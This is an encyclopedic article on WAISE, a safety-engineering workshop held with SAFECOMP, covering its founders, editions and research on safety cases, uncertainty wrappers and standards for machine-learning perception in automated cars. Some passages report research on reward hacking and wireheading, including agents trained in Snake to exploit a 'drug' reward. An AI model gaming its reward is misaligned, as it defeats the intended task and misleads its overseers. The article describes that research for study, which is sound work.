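# WAISE, the International Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering

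## The founding of the workshop in 2018 and the people who have run it

The International Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering (WAISE) is a one-day meeting on machine learning in safety-critical systems, whose failure can kill or injure people or do serious damage. It has run every year since 2018 alongside SAFECOMP, a European conference on the safety of computer systems. Many of its papers deal with cars, and others with aircraft, robots or medical software. The founders also wanted to hear from people who study alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the aims its designers or users intend. In 2018 those people rarely met safety engineers.

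Technical Committee 7 of the European Workshop on Industrial Computer Systems (EWICS TC7), a committee of industrial computing specialists, founded the host conference, SAFECOMP, in 1979, according to SAFECOMP's *Conference Program and Practical Information* (2018). The conference is fairly small. In 2025, 198 people attended it and its workshops in Stockholm, according to SAFECOMP's *The 44th International Conference on Computer Safety, Reliability and Security* (2025). Half of them came from industry.

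The workshops take place the day before the main conference and are easier to get into. In 2018 the main programme committee accepted 20 of 63 submissions, while the workshops accepted 49 of 73. Erwin Schoitsch, who chaired the workshops that year, explained that the selection criteria were deliberately different because the workshops were meant to include work in progress and potentially controversial topics. At least three independent reviewers still assess every paper, and Springer publishes the accepted ones in a separate volume of its Lecture Notes in Computer Science. The rules for 2026 are much the same, with full papers running from 6 to 12 pages (SAFECOMP, 2026). A WAISE paper has therefore passed peer review, but it is often a proposal or a first attempt, and it makes sense to read it as one.

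### Why learned models are hard for safety engineers

Safety engineering is the discipline of finding a system's hazards, reducing their risk and showing that the remaining risk is acceptable. It starts with hazard analysis, a systematic search for the ways a system could cause harm. An automatic emergency brake, for example, might engage too late, so that the car hits a pedestrian, or engage for no reason, so that a truck hits the car from behind. Engineers work backwards from each event to the faults that could cause it, such as a failed sensor, a wrong threshold or a delayed message. They estimate how likely and how severe the harm is, write requirements that reduce the risk, and trace each requirement to the part of the design that meets it and the test that checks it.

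The safety case (also called an assurance case) combines this into a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers often draw it as a diagram of claims and supporting evidence in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). The argument is structured so that an outside assessor can challenge it claim by claim.

Engineers need a safety argument as well as tests, because showing a very low failure rate by testing alone would take too long. Suppose dangerous failures occur independently at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance of seeing none in n hours is then e^(−λn). Setting that chance to 5% gives λ = ln 20 / n, or about 3/n, which is the lowest failure rate that n hours without a dangerous failure can support with 95% confidence. For random faults in its most critical electronics, the car industry uses a rate on the order of one dangerous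 failure in 100 million hours. To support that rate, a manufacturer would need about 300 million hours without a dangerous failure, and would strictly have to start again after any change to the software. Nobody can do this for each release, so engineers rely heavily on what they know about the design.

Engineers know much less about a trained model. They train a pedestrian detector because nobody can write a complete specification of what a pedestrian looks like, but without a specification they have little to trace a test back to. They can also read every one of the network's millions of weights and still not learn why it missed a person with an umbrella. The network's behaviour comes from its data, so if the training images contain few wheelchairs, that gap is a design fault, but a code review won't reveal it. Nor will a code review reveal distribution shift, a difference between the data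 a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. A detector can get worse when the weather changes, even though nothing in it has broken.

This removes much of the evidence that safety cases used to rest on, though a safety case is still possible. Most of what WAISE has published since is an attempt to replace that evidence.

### The founders and their call for papers

Four people organised the first edition, held in Västerås, Sweden, on 18 September 2018. Huascar Espinoza worked at CEA LIST, a French public research institute, and Orlando Avila-García worked at the IT company Atos. Rob Alexander was at the University of York, a long-standing centre of safety-case research, and Andreas Theodorou was at the University of Bath.

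Their steering committee, a more surprising group, included Stuart Russell of Berkeley, co-author of the standard AI textbook and by then one of the best-known academic voices on alignment. Mark Nitzberg came from Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI, and Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville writes on whether people could control an AI more capable than themselves. The other members were Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University, a safety engineer who specialises in embedded software and self-driving cars; Raja Chatila, a roboticist at Sorbonne University; and Nozha Boujemaa of the French computing institute INRIA.

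Faria (2018), in *WAISE 2018*, forwarded the organisers' call for papers to a system safety mailing list. In the call, the organisers describe approaches to AI safety as ranging from moral philosophy to engineering practice, and argue that safe machines need both. They single out the combination of autonomy and "inscrutability" as especially difficult in safety-critical applications.

The list of 29 topics follows the same plan. Some would have suited any SAFECOMP workshop, such as safety standards and certification, runtime monitoring, and continuous verification and validation. Others come directly from alignment research, including "the values alignment problem" and the alignment of goals. The call also lists reward hacking, where a system collects its reward without doing the task the reward was meant to encourage, and scalable oversight, the problem of supervising a system whose work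 people cannot check in full. The list includes all five problems from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the 2016 paper by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues that set much of the field's early agenda. A few entries, such as "Zero-sum and the trolley problem", are hard to classify.

*37th SAFECOMP Workshops 2018* (2018), a listing in the computer-science bibliography dblp, includes 17 WAISE papers, more than any of the other four workshops had that year and over a third of the joint volume. Koopman opened the day with a keynote on the technical and social issues of autonomous vehicle safety. Each of the six sessions ended in a debate panel, with discussants the organisers had assigned to the papers. Driving was the main topic, and even in a session with four papers on uncertainty, three were about automated driving.

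### Four papers from the first year

Four of the 17 show how the two communities met, and how far apart they still were.

Alexandre Moreira Nascimento and eight colleagues addressed the gap in *Concerns on the Differences Between AI and System Safety Mindsets Impacting Autonomous Vehicles Safety*. Writing after fatal accidents with automated cars, they did an exploratory review of the literature and found that AI researchers and safety researchers disagree about how AI affects the risk of an autonomous vehicle. They warned that this disagreement could become dangerous as AI moves into cars, and they suggested research topics to narrow it. The diagnosis is plausible, and the existence of WAISE is some evidence for it. But the paper is six pages long, and they describe their review as preliminary. A literature review also covers only what a field publishes, which differs from how its members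 think when they build something. A study of engineers at work in the same car company would have tested the claim better.

In *What Is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?*, John Bragg and Ibrahim Habli approached reinforcement learning from the perspective of safety engineering. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Bragg and Habli sketched a high-level argument that could serve as the basis of a safety case for such a system. They centred it on the choice of reward and cost, since that choice shapes every decision the system will make. A hazard analysis produces a list of things that must not happen. Someone then has to express that list in numbers, and a system that optimises the numbers will exploit whatever they leave out. An alignment researcher would call this reward hacking, which a safety engineer would treat as a hazard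 that the requirements failed to cover.

Bragg and Habli's paper has aged best of the four, mainly because it gives an assessor something to examine. It is still an outline, and its argument holds only if the reward captures the hazards well enough, which nobody yet knows how to show. A system that keeps learning in use is even harder to assess, because it can drift away from the version the evidence describes. Bragg and Habli did not claim to have solved these problems, and they closed with the challenges that remain before anyone could deploy such a system with confidence.

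Vahid Behzadan, Arslan Munir and Yampolskiy discussed both present systems and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the breadth of human ability, in *A Psychopathological Approach to Safety Engineering in AI and AGI*. Engineers can sometimes prove a control system safe by reachability analysis, which means computing every state the system could get into and checking that none is dangerous. The three researchers argued that AI is becoming too complex for this, and proposed to model, diagnose and treat harmful behaviour as a psychological disorder instead.

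The idea is interesting but shaky, because a human diagnosis presupposes some notion of healthy functioning, and AI systems have no agreed equivalent. A system that hacks its reward is not ill in any obvious sense, since it does exactly what its training rewarded. Calling the behaviour an addiction later suggested useful experiments, but an assessor can't use the label to estimate how often the behaviour will occur, which is what a safety case needs.

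The paper furthest from engineering was *AI Safety and Reproducibility*, by Gopal Sarma, Nick Hay and Adam Safron. It argues that designers who want AI systems to respect human values will draw on findings about those values from neuropsychology and neighbouring fields. Psychologists had by then spent years discovering that many published results in their field do not replicate. The paper therefore calls for a systematic effort to identify the key findings and repeat the studies behind them before anyone builds on them.

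This is sound advice about evidence, and a safety engineer would find it familiar, but its link to AI is unclear. Much work on value alignment tries to infer what people want from their choices or feedback, using only a crude model of how people choose. Better psychology might improve that model, but the paper would need to show which finding changes which design. Replication also cannot settle which values a system should follow when people disagree.

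The programme kept the groups somewhat apart. The organisers scheduled Bragg and Habli's paper in the morning, among papers on machine learning reliability. The papers by Behzadan's and Sarma's groups shared a late-afternoon session on "human-inspired approaches". Ilse Verdiesen, who had presented a paper on autonomous weapons, was the discussant. Of the three steering committee members interested in alignment, only Yampolskiy contributed a paper.

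### The committees and editions since then

The steering committee had changed by the second edition. Russell, Chatila and Koopman remained, but Yampolskiy, Nitzberg and Boujemaa were no longer listed (WAISE, 2019). Espinoza and Alexander had moved up from the organising committee, and Virginia Dignum of Umeå University, who works on AI ethics, had joined. Value alignment and scalable oversight were also no longer among the topics in the 2019 call. It is unclear whether the committee changes had anything to do with this.

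Theodorou, by then also at Umeå, stayed on as an organiser in 2019. The newcomers were Zakaria Chihani of CEA LIST, Simos Gerasimou of York and Guillaume Charpiat of INRIA. WAISE's *Call for Contributions* (2022) names Gerasimou, Avila-García, Mauricio Castillo-Effen of the defence company Lockheed Martin, Chih-Hong Cheng and Chihani. WAISE's *Call for Contributions* (2024) names the same five, although Cheng had moved from the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS to Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden. Neither call lists a steering committee. CEA LIST and York, which both do safety and verification research, were represented among the organisers in all four of these years. None of the organisers in those years came from a centre for alignment research.

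| Year | City | WAISE papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Västerås | 17 |
| 2019 | Turku | 13 |
| 2020 | Lisbon (online) | 11 |
| 2021 | York (online) | 10 |
| 2022 | Munich | 7 |
| 2023 | Toulouse | 12 |
| 2024 | Florence | 11 |
| 2025 | Stockholm | 9 |
| 2026 | Valencia (date set: 22 September) | – |

The first eight editions included 90 papers, and the first edition remains the largest. WAISE supplied 13 of the 34 workshop papers in 2019, according to dblp's *38th SAFECOMP Workshops 2019* (2019), but only 9 of the 43 in *Computer Safety, Reliability, and Security. SAFECOMP 2025 Workshops*, edited by Törngren, Gallina and colleagues (2025). One likely reason for the smaller share is that other SAFECOMP workshops now cover AI too. In 2018 WAISE was the only one with AI in its name. The 2026 programme has two more, one on overreliance on AI and one on dependable AI in embedded systems, and papers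 on machine learning also appear in the older workshops.

### SafeAI and AISafety

WAISE also competed with two workshops that had nearly the same purpose at much larger AI conferences. SafeAI met at the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), and AISafety at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI).

SafeAI's stated aim, to explore new ideas on AI safety engineering, ethically aligned design, regulation and standards, matches the WAISE call almost word for word. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge records 22 papers at SafeAI's January 2019 edition in Honolulu, four months after WAISE met in Västerås. Koopman had a paper there on how many driving conditions, objects and events an automated car has to handle, and Rob Ashmore, a WAISE author and session chair, had one on requirements for machine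 learning.

Two of the four papers above had sequels at SafeAI. Sarma, Safron and Hay presented further work on neuropsychology and AI safety. Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir turned their psychiatric analogy into an experiment on wireheading, where an agent gets its reward from a shortcut that bypasses the intended task. They worked out conditions under which an agent becomes addicted, then produced the addiction in simulation by training agents to play the video game Snake with a "drug" seed added alongside the ordinary food. This answers part of the complaint about the 2018 paper, since researchers can test for an addiction whose conditions are stated, but an experiment in Snake is still far from a general method of diagnosis.

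AISafety has a direct personal link to WAISE. dblp's *AISafety@IJCAI 2019* (2019) gives Espinoza as first editor of the proceedings, and Theodorou and Dignum each co-wrote a paper. The meeting took place in Macao in August 2019, a month before WAISE's second edition, and it drew the sort of alignment work that the 2018 WAISE call had asked for:

- Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented a way to penalise side effects. The agent loses reward when its actions make states of the world harder to reach than they would have been had it done nothing.
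- Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli presented *Conservative Agency*, on the same problem.
- Arushi Majha, Sayan Sarkar and Davide Zagami classified kinds of wireheading.

Judging by their titles, none of the 13 WAISE papers from that September is comparable. Behzadan returned, but with a method for testing how well learned policies resist attack. There was less movement in the other direction, but John McDermid, Yan Jia and Habli, all safety researchers at York, gave the invited talk in Macao, on a framework for assuring autonomous systems.

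The pattern continued in 2023, when *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* appeared at SafeAI. Russell, still the most prominent alignment researcher to have served on a WAISE committee, wrote it with Peter Barnett, Rachel Freedman and Justin Svegliato. The paper examines which human teacher a system should consult when it learns a reward from people's comparisons, and finds that the less rational teacher is often the more informative one. Alignment researchers had reason to prefer SafeAI, an AAAI workshop, because they mostly work in machine learning and could present there to their own field. At a SAFECOMP workshop like WAISE, they would present to a few dozen safety engineers. That audience may have been the better one for the founders' purpose, but it offered less to a young researcher's career.

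AISafety was still running in 2024, when it accepted 8 of 11 submissions and gave special attention to reinforcement learning. It is harder to establish whether SafeAI at AAAI has continued. A workshop of the same name, focused on AI agents, was on the 2026 programme of a different conference, Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence. SafeAI (2026) describes that edition as the workshop's second, so it evidently belongs to a separate series.

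## Safety cases for machine learning in automated driving, 2019 to 2024

Driving stayed the main topic of WAISE after its first year. Judging by the titles in dblp's *39th SAFECOMP Workshops 2020* (2020), at least five of the 11 papers in 2020 dealt with it. The car industry had good reason to take part because it wanted to use deep learning for perception functions, which turn sensor data into a description of an automated system's surroundings, and its safety standards offered little help with that. Two of the 2020 papers came out of KI Absicherung, an industry project on safe AI for automated driving funded by the German economics ministry. According to Schwalbe (2023), in *Methods for the Safety Assurance of Perception DNNs in AD*, the project aimed to make the safety of such AI functions "provable". Its test case was pedestrian detection in single camera or lidar frames.

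ISO 26262, the automotive industry's main safety standard, covers functional safety, or safety from hazards caused by malfunctioning electronics or software, such as a short circuit. But a pedestrian detector can miss a person even when every chip works and the code runs as written. ISO 21448 covers safety from hazards of this kind, called safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). ISO issued it as a preliminary specification in 2019 and as a full standard in 2022.

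Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, explain how SOTIF engineers trace a hazard. Suppose a network was trained on nothing like a new road sign that orders drivers to stop. This gap in training is a "safety concern", the source of a "functional insufficiency", here the network's inability to cope with such signs. The insufficiency does no harm until the car meets the sign, which is the "triggering condition". The network then fails to recognise the sign, and the car may drive on. If the network mistakes it for another sign that also means stop, the car stops anyway and there is no hazard. An error rate for the network alone is therefore a poor measure of safety, because the harm depends on how the rest of the car responds to each error.

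### A safety case for a pedestrian detector

*A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) explains that a safety case in Goal Structuring Notation starts with a claim, called the top goal. Engineers use a strategy to break this goal into sub-goals, which they keep dividing until each one is supported by a piece of evidence, called a "solution". They can also attach the context in which a claim holds and the assumptions behind it.

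For a camera-based detector that triggers an automatic emergency brake, the top claim might be that the detector is acceptably safe for this use on city streets at up to 50 km/h. The context would define those streets and the weather, and one assumption would be that the camera works, which ISO 26262 covers. A simple strategy is to argue separately about the data, the model, the testing and the monitoring during use.

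| Branch | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The images represent the streets the car will use, and their labels are right | Collection plan, counts of weather and pedestrian types, label audits |
| Model | The network relies on sensible features, and small changes to an image do not upset it | Analysis of its internal features, robustness tests |
| Testing | The detector misses few enough of the pedestrians who matter | Results on independent test images, with dangerous misses counted more heavily |
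| Monitoring | The car notices when the detector is unreliable and reacts safely | Tests of the monitors, reports from the road, a procedure for updates |

The two papers from KI Absicherung supply most of the detail. In *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (2020), Willers, Sudholt and colleagues, all at the car supplier Bosch, listed nine safety concerns about deep learning in perception and ten ways to mitigate them. Gesina Schwalbe and six colleagues, most of them from carmakers and suppliers, worked out how to organise the safety argument, using a pedestrian detector with an emergency brake as their example. Schwalbe later included that paper in a doctoral thesis, *Concept Embedding Analysis Based Methods for the Safety Assurance* (2022).

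The data branch is difficult because people describe a street in words such as "rain" or "dusk", while a network receives pixel values. A team can count its rainy scenes and still miss some regularity in the pixels. Willers and colleagues therefore proposed first specifying the conditions and checking their frequencies, then searching the raw data for gaps that the description had missed. Wrong labels can also impair training, and those in the test set can hide the resulting errors.

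Schwalbe and colleagues wanted evidence that the model itself had learned the right thing. Because people often wait at crossings, a network trained on biased images might predict a pedestrian below every traffic light and still score well on test images from the same streets. In the thesis, Schwalbe looked for such errors by attaching a small linear model to a layer of a trained network and teaching it, from a few labelled examples, to find a concept such as "eye". A monitor could then check the detector against rules such as "eyes usually belong to an obstacle", and in experiments this exposed a substantial number of errors. The method is promising, but someone has to show that the small model really finds eyes. Willers and colleagues made the same point about all such techniques, which were the only mitigation they could offer for a network's incomprehensibility.

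Common test metrics count every missed pedestrian equally, so a person 500 metres away from a car driving at 30 km/h weighs as much as a person right in front of it. The timing of misses also matters, because tracking software can bridge one missed frame but not a long run of them. Consecutive frames are nearly identical, so whatever causes one miss will often cause the next four. Multiplying the miss rates of individual frames, as if the misses were independent, therefore underestimates the chance of a long run. For a detector that misses a pedestrian in 2% of frames, this calculation puts the chance of missing five frames in a row at about three in a billion.

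Rare situations are even harder to test, because a team can wait a very long time to film a dangerous one by chance. If the team adds staged ones to the main test set, the set no longer matches the distribution of situations on the road, so the measured error rate no longer applies there. Willers and colleagues considered a separate test set for rare cases, but noted that a case can be rare for a network without looking rare to a person.

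The monitoring branch is harder because many networks are overconfident, and some common designs can give arbitrarily high confidence to inputs far from their training data. Schwalbe and colleagues suggested several checks around the network, including out-of-distribution detection, which recognises inputs unlike the training data, and plausibility checks on the output, which could flag a pedestrian who vanishes in clear sight. If a check fails, the car can slow down gently. Because conditions on the road change after a car is sold, Willers and colleagues expected manufacturers to collect new data, retrain the network offline and validate it again before sending it to the cars.

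Three other papers dealt with the overall form of the argument. In 2020 Ernest Wozniak and three colleagues published a safety case pattern, a template that engineers can reuse, for arguing that a machine learning component correctly implements its safety requirements, because ISO 26262 does not cover machine learning. John Birch and eight colleagues, including Ibrahim Habli, presented a structured argument for SOTIF. SOTIF concerns the whole vehicle function, so the case for a detector would be only one part of such an argument. A year later Michael Mock and six colleagues published *An Integrated Approach to a Safety Argumentation*, on AI-based perception in cars, which dblp lists under the 40th SAFECOMP Workshops. According to Abrecht and colleagues, Mock's group worked systematically through the safety concerns and matched them with mitigations.

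This body of work is useful mainly as a checklist. An assessor can ask a manufacturer about each of the nine concerns and easily spot a missing answer, but it is much less clear when an answer is good enough. Willers and colleagues wrote that it "remains an open question when a specific safety concern is sufficiently mitigated", and Schwalbe's group left it to later work to assess what each method contributes. For example, some testers measure neuron coverage, the share of a network's units that the tests activate, but nobody had evidence that any particular level of coverage makes a car safe.

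### UL 4600

In 2019, Philip Koopman, Uma Ferrell, Frank Fratrik and Michael Wagner presented *A Safety Standard Approach for Fully Autonomous Vehicles*, which dblp lists among that year's WAISE papers. They proposed a standard that would prescribe what a safety case has to cover and leave the design of the vehicle to the manufacturer. An outside assessor would review the case, and lessons from the road would be used to update both the case and the standard.

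The same approach underlay the first draft of UL 4600, which the safety organisation UL published on 1 April 2020. "We're not standardizing the product," Koopman said in Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. The document ran to 281 pages, largely because of its prompts, which are long lists of topics that a manufacturer should consider. UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020) describes the prompts for light road vehicles as extensive, but UL's *Intent and key principles* states that the standard contains no pass/fail criteria for safety and sets no acceptable level of risk.

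This is a reasonable choice for a young technology, since a fixed test would soon be out of date and manufacturers would design systems to pass it. But it leaves the hardest judgement to the manufacturer and the assessor. In the pedestrian example, UL 4600 would lead the team to justify its training data and monitors, but would not set a limit on how many pedestrians the system may miss.

At WAISE in 2021, Kenji Taguchi and Fuyuki Ishikawa presented an evaluation of how far the safety case framework of Uber ATG, Uber's self-driving unit, conformed to UL 4600. One of the unit's test cars had killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Such an evaluation can expose topics that a company has left out, but it can't establish that the company's cars are safe, because a framework sets out the claims the company means to support, not the evidence for them.

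### Whether the conclusion follows

GSN does not check that a claim follows from the ones below it, so the top claim in a diagram can be false even when all the others are true. *The missing link* (2021) proposes a safety case template for perception and acknowledges that rigour is hard to ensure when the steps are informal. In *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures*, Cheng, Schuster and Burton (2021) showed how easily an argument can omit a step. Their work, presented at WAISE in 2022, is probably the workshop's sharpest criticism of safety cases.

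Cheng and colleagues began with intersection over union, the usual measure of how well a detector locates a pedestrian. The detector and a human labeller each draw a box around the person, and the measure divides the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover. If the detector's box lies inside the labelled box and covers 80% of it, the score is 0.8, but the car may treat the uncovered fifth as free road. If the detector's box contains the whole labelled box and is three times as large, the score is only one third, although a car that stays out of the detector's box will not hit the pedestrian. The researchers therefore called a detection safe if the detector's box contains the labelled box.

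Their remedy was to make the boxes bigger. They measured how much each predicted box would have to grow to cover its label, and took the largest values in the training data. In their example these were 1.9 times the width and 1.2 times the height. In use, the software enlarges every box by those amounts. They then drew a small safety case with two premises:

- The training data faithfully represent the conditions of use.
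- On the training data, the enlarged boxes always cover the labels.

The argument's conclusion was that the enlarged boxes will always cover the pedestrians when the system is in use. The argument looks convincing, but the three researchers found that the conclusion did not follow when they translated it into formal logic, because nobody had stated that the labels themselves cover the pedestrians. They added this premise and the rule that if A covers B and B covers C, then A covers C. A theorem prover then confirmed the argument.

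In the pedestrian example, the label audit belongs to the data branch, and a team short of money might treat it as optional. Without the audit, the testing branch fails too, because a detector can match every label and still leave part of a person uncovered.

The gap also undermines a common way of quantifying confidence in safety cases. Some engineers assign a confidence value to each piece of evidence and combine the values with Dempster-Shafer theory, a calculus for degrees of belief. If they had full confidence in both original premises, they might report full confidence in the conclusion, even though it did not follow from them. Cheng and colleagues concluded that such a figure is at best an upper bound.

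Their own proof has a large weakness, which they partly acknowledge. They call their version of the first premise "extremely strong" because it requires that whatever holds for the network on the training images also holds in use. Every training image belongs to the training set, so the premise, taken literally, implies that the car will never meet a new image, which no manufacturer could support. Enlarging the boxes also does nothing for a pedestrian the detector misses completely, and very large boxes could make the car brake for people on the pavement. The proof is valuable for finding hidden assumptions, but it does not make the detector safe.

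### Putting numbers on the doubt

Simon Burton, one of the three, returned to the problem two years later with a method for weaker and more realistic evidence. In *Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation of Quantitative ML Safety Requirements*, Burton, Herd and Zacchi (2024) argued that it is often unclear how a metric relates to a safety requirement, what target value to choose and how far to trust the result. They used Subjective Logic, which extends probability by representing uncertainty explicitly.

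An opinion in Subjective Logic divides a total of 1 among belief, disbelief and uncertainty. In the usual way of forming one from test results, r successes and s failures give

belief = r / (r + s + 2), disbelief = s / (r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2).

If a detector finds 98 of 100 pedestrians, belief is about 0.96 and uncertainty 0.02. If it finds 9,800 of 10,000, belief rises to 0.98 and uncertainty falls to 0.0002. The success rate is 98% in both tests, but a safety case ought to place more trust in the larger one.

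Herd and Burton applied similar reasoning in *Can You Trust Your ML Metrics?*, a related paper published outside WAISE. They considered the size of the test sample and the model's calibration, which is how well its stated confidence matches its actual accuracy. Fraunhofer's *Machine learning metrics as indicator for AI safety* gives the example of a model with a measured recall (the share of real objects it finds) of 98%. Accounting for measurement uncertainty gives a cautious estimate of 96%, and also accounting for calibration lowers it to about 95%. If the requirement were 97%, the model would pass on its measured recall but fail on the cautious estimate.

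The formula gives a better estimate of recall than a bare percentage, and an assessor could use it today. It only partly answers the objection, because it treats the test images as a fair sample of the road. If the test set contains no wheelchairs, a larger test of the same kind only makes the team more confident in the wrong number. A better estimate also doesn't set the target for recall, so someone still has to work out from the behaviour of the whole car whether 97% is enough.

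Burton and Herd (2023) cautioned that there was still significant debate over whether anyone can make a convincing safety argument for functions as complex as camera-based obstacle detection. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025), a proposal for structuring the safety case of an automated vehicle, requires the case to include a separate "soundness argument" about the methods used and the uncertainty they leave.

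### The reasonable driver

Koopman and William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, applied negligence law to the question of "safe enough" in *A Reasonable Driver Standard for Automated Vehicle Safety*, a 2023 WAISE paper. They proposed that courts judge each crash separately by asking what an attentive and unimpaired human driver would have done in the same situation. The manufacturer would be liable for the automated vehicle's driving only if the vehicle did worse than that driver would have, just as a negligent human driver is liable.

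In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024), Koopman and Widen argue against the popular idea that an automated car is safe enough once it causes less harm on average than human drivers do. They point out that a fair human baseline is hard to construct, and that an average can hide a transfer of risk. For example, if automated cars cut a city's road deaths from 100 a year to 50 but pedestrian deaths rose from 20 to 30, people who never chose to ride in the cars would be worse off, even though fewer people died overall.

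Under the proposed standard, a recall of 99.9% for the pedestrian detector would be no defence if the car hit a clearly visible person whom any attentive driver would have avoided. This matches how most people think about blame, and it gives manufacturers a reason to keep fixing rare failures after the average looks good. The standard is less useful to engineers, because a court applies it after someone has been hurt, while a manufacturer has to decide about release beforehand. It may also demand too little of a machine that sees in every direction and never tires, since the machine might avoid crashes that a reasonable person could not. The proposal therefore complements a safety case but cannot replace one.

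### The standards in 2026

ISO 21448 began as a publicly available specification (PAS), a provisional form that ISO must eventually turn into another kind of document or withdraw, and became a full standard in 2022. It gives car companies a process for dealing with SOTIF, but Cheng and colleagues noted that the method in the 2019 version is high-level and leaves a good deal to interpretation. UL 4600 had reached its third edition by the time Koopman and Widen cited it in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024). ISO published the newest of the three documents, ISO/PAS 8800, in December 2024. It deals specifically with AI in road vehicles.

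WAISE has documented connections with UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800. The 2019 paper by Koopman's group gave the workshop an early look at the approach behind the first draft of UL 4600, but UL and Koopman's company were already drafting the standard, so it did not originate there. The evidence of influence is stronger for ISO/PAS 8800. Abrecht and colleagues state that the specification, then still in preparation, was inspired by the concept of safety concerns, which they trace to the WAISE paper by Willers and colleagues. Two of them co-wrote that earlier paper, so they are not neutral, and they do not identify which parts of the specification the concept inspired.

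Abrecht and colleagues also expanded the list from nine concerns to fourteen after feedback from engineers. One addition is the mismatch between what developers intend, what they specify and what the trained network does. The researchers call this an alignment concern and cite work on machine learning safety by Dan Hendrycks and others, though they limit it to the conditions in which the car is meant to drive.

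## Measuring uncertainty and verifying neural networks, 2018 to 2025

A safety case for a pedestrian detector needs evidence that the output is right often enough. UL 4600 sets no figure for "enough", and it is not obvious how an engineer could justify one. A network's confidence score is a poor guide, since many networks are overconfident. WAISE researchers have looked for a more reliable measure since the first edition. Michael Kläs of Fraunhofer IESE, a German software engineering institute, has been the most persistent, co-writing WAISE papers on the problem in 2018, 2019, 2020 and 2023.

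### Three sources of uncertainty

In the 2018 paper, Kläs and Anna Maria Vollmer sorted the uncertainty in a model's output by where it comes from. Kläs (2018), in *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI and Machine Learning*, explains the classification with traffic signs:

- Model fit: the network makes some errors because of what it did or did not learn.
- Data quality: darkness, poor focus or low resolution causes further errors.
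- Scope compliance: the car may be somewhere the developers never meant the model to work, as when a model tested on German signs meets American ones.

The last of these can get worse even if the car is never driven anywhere new, because traffic signs change. Germany introduced, changed or withdrew more than 40 in 2017 alone.

Each source of uncertainty needs different evidence. Ordinary testing measures model fit, a rain sensor can help assess data quality, and a satellite position can show that the car has left Germany. Kläs also gave a good reason to estimate uncertainty outside the model. Knowing that an image has low resolution doesn't help a network tell a stop sign from a speed limit sign, so training tends to discard that information, even though it helps in judging whether the answer may be wrong.

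### The uncertainty wrapper

An uncertainty wrapper is a component placed around a trained model that estimates how likely its current output is to be wrong. Kläs and Sembach introduced the concept and its mathematics at WAISE in 2019, and a year later Kläs and Lisa Jöckel presented a framework for building wrappers, with pedestrian detection as the example. Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs (2022), in *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*, describe how it works:

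1. Engineers define the scope, such as city streets in Germany, and choose signals that show whether the car is inside it.
2. They choose quality factors that a person can understand, such as rain or distance, and a way to measure each.
3. An algorithm learns a decision tree from cases where the model was right or wrong. The tree splits the cases by one factor at a time until each group, or leaf, contains situations with a similar error rate.
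4. Engineers run the model on fresh calibration data that represent the scope, and count the errors in each leaf.
5. They turn each count into an upper bound on the error rate, at a confidence level they have chosen.
6. On the road, the wrapper looks up the leaf for the current situation and combines its bound with the chance that the car is out of scope.

In *Managing Uncertainty for Data-Driven Components*, Kläs and Jöckel give an example in which a network reads a sign as a 50 km/h limit and the engineers ask for a bound on the chance of error at 99.99% confidence. On a dry German road, the wrapper puts that chance below 0.2%. In rain of 7 mm an hour the bound rises to 1.7%, and in New York it is 100%, so the car should not rely on the reading there.

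The bound in step 5 uses the same reasoning as the calculation for failure-free hours of operation. Suppose a leaf contains 1,000 independent test cases and the model gets all of them right. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^1000. Setting this to 5% gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000), or about 0.003, so the engineer can claim a failure rate below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. A single failure would raise the bound to about 0.47%. With no failures, the bound at 99.99% confidence would be about 0.92%. Narrower leaves describe a situation more precisely, but each has fewer cases and so a weaker bound.

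Gerber and colleagues tested wrappers on a pedestrian detector in a driving simulator, using 1.2 million data points to learn the decision tree and about 400,000 each for calibration and evaluation. They used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted chance of an error and the outcome (1 for an error, 0 for none). Lower scores are better. The decision tree scored 0.122, compared with 0.203 for always predicting the average error rate, and it almost never understated the risk.

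A tree splits its inputs at fixed thresholds, however, so the estimate can jump when a pedestrian moves from 14.9 to 15.1 metres away. The researchers tried five smoother methods. The best, a random forest that averages many trees, scored slightly better than the single tree, at 0.119. But all five were far more overconfident, which makes the single tree the better choice for a safety case.

The simulator made the task easier by recording the distance and the weather exactly. A real car has to measure both, and if it fails to detect a pedestrian, it cannot measure the distance to that person unless another sensor has detected them.

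### A budget for errors

Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, worked out how such bounds could be used in a safety case. In their example, engineers want 99.99% confidence that a car will miss a stop sign without warning in at most 0.2% of cases. If they test the network on 100,000 images of stop signs, it must miss fewer than 149.

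The allowance shrinks quickly once the engineers account for other weaknesses. If 0.1% of the labels are wrong, and each wrong label might hide a miss, the network must miss fewer than 64. If the car is out of scope 0.05% of the time, that uses up a quarter of the 0.2%, because Kläs and colleagues assume that the network always fails there. A monitor that catches some of the misses restores part of the allowance.

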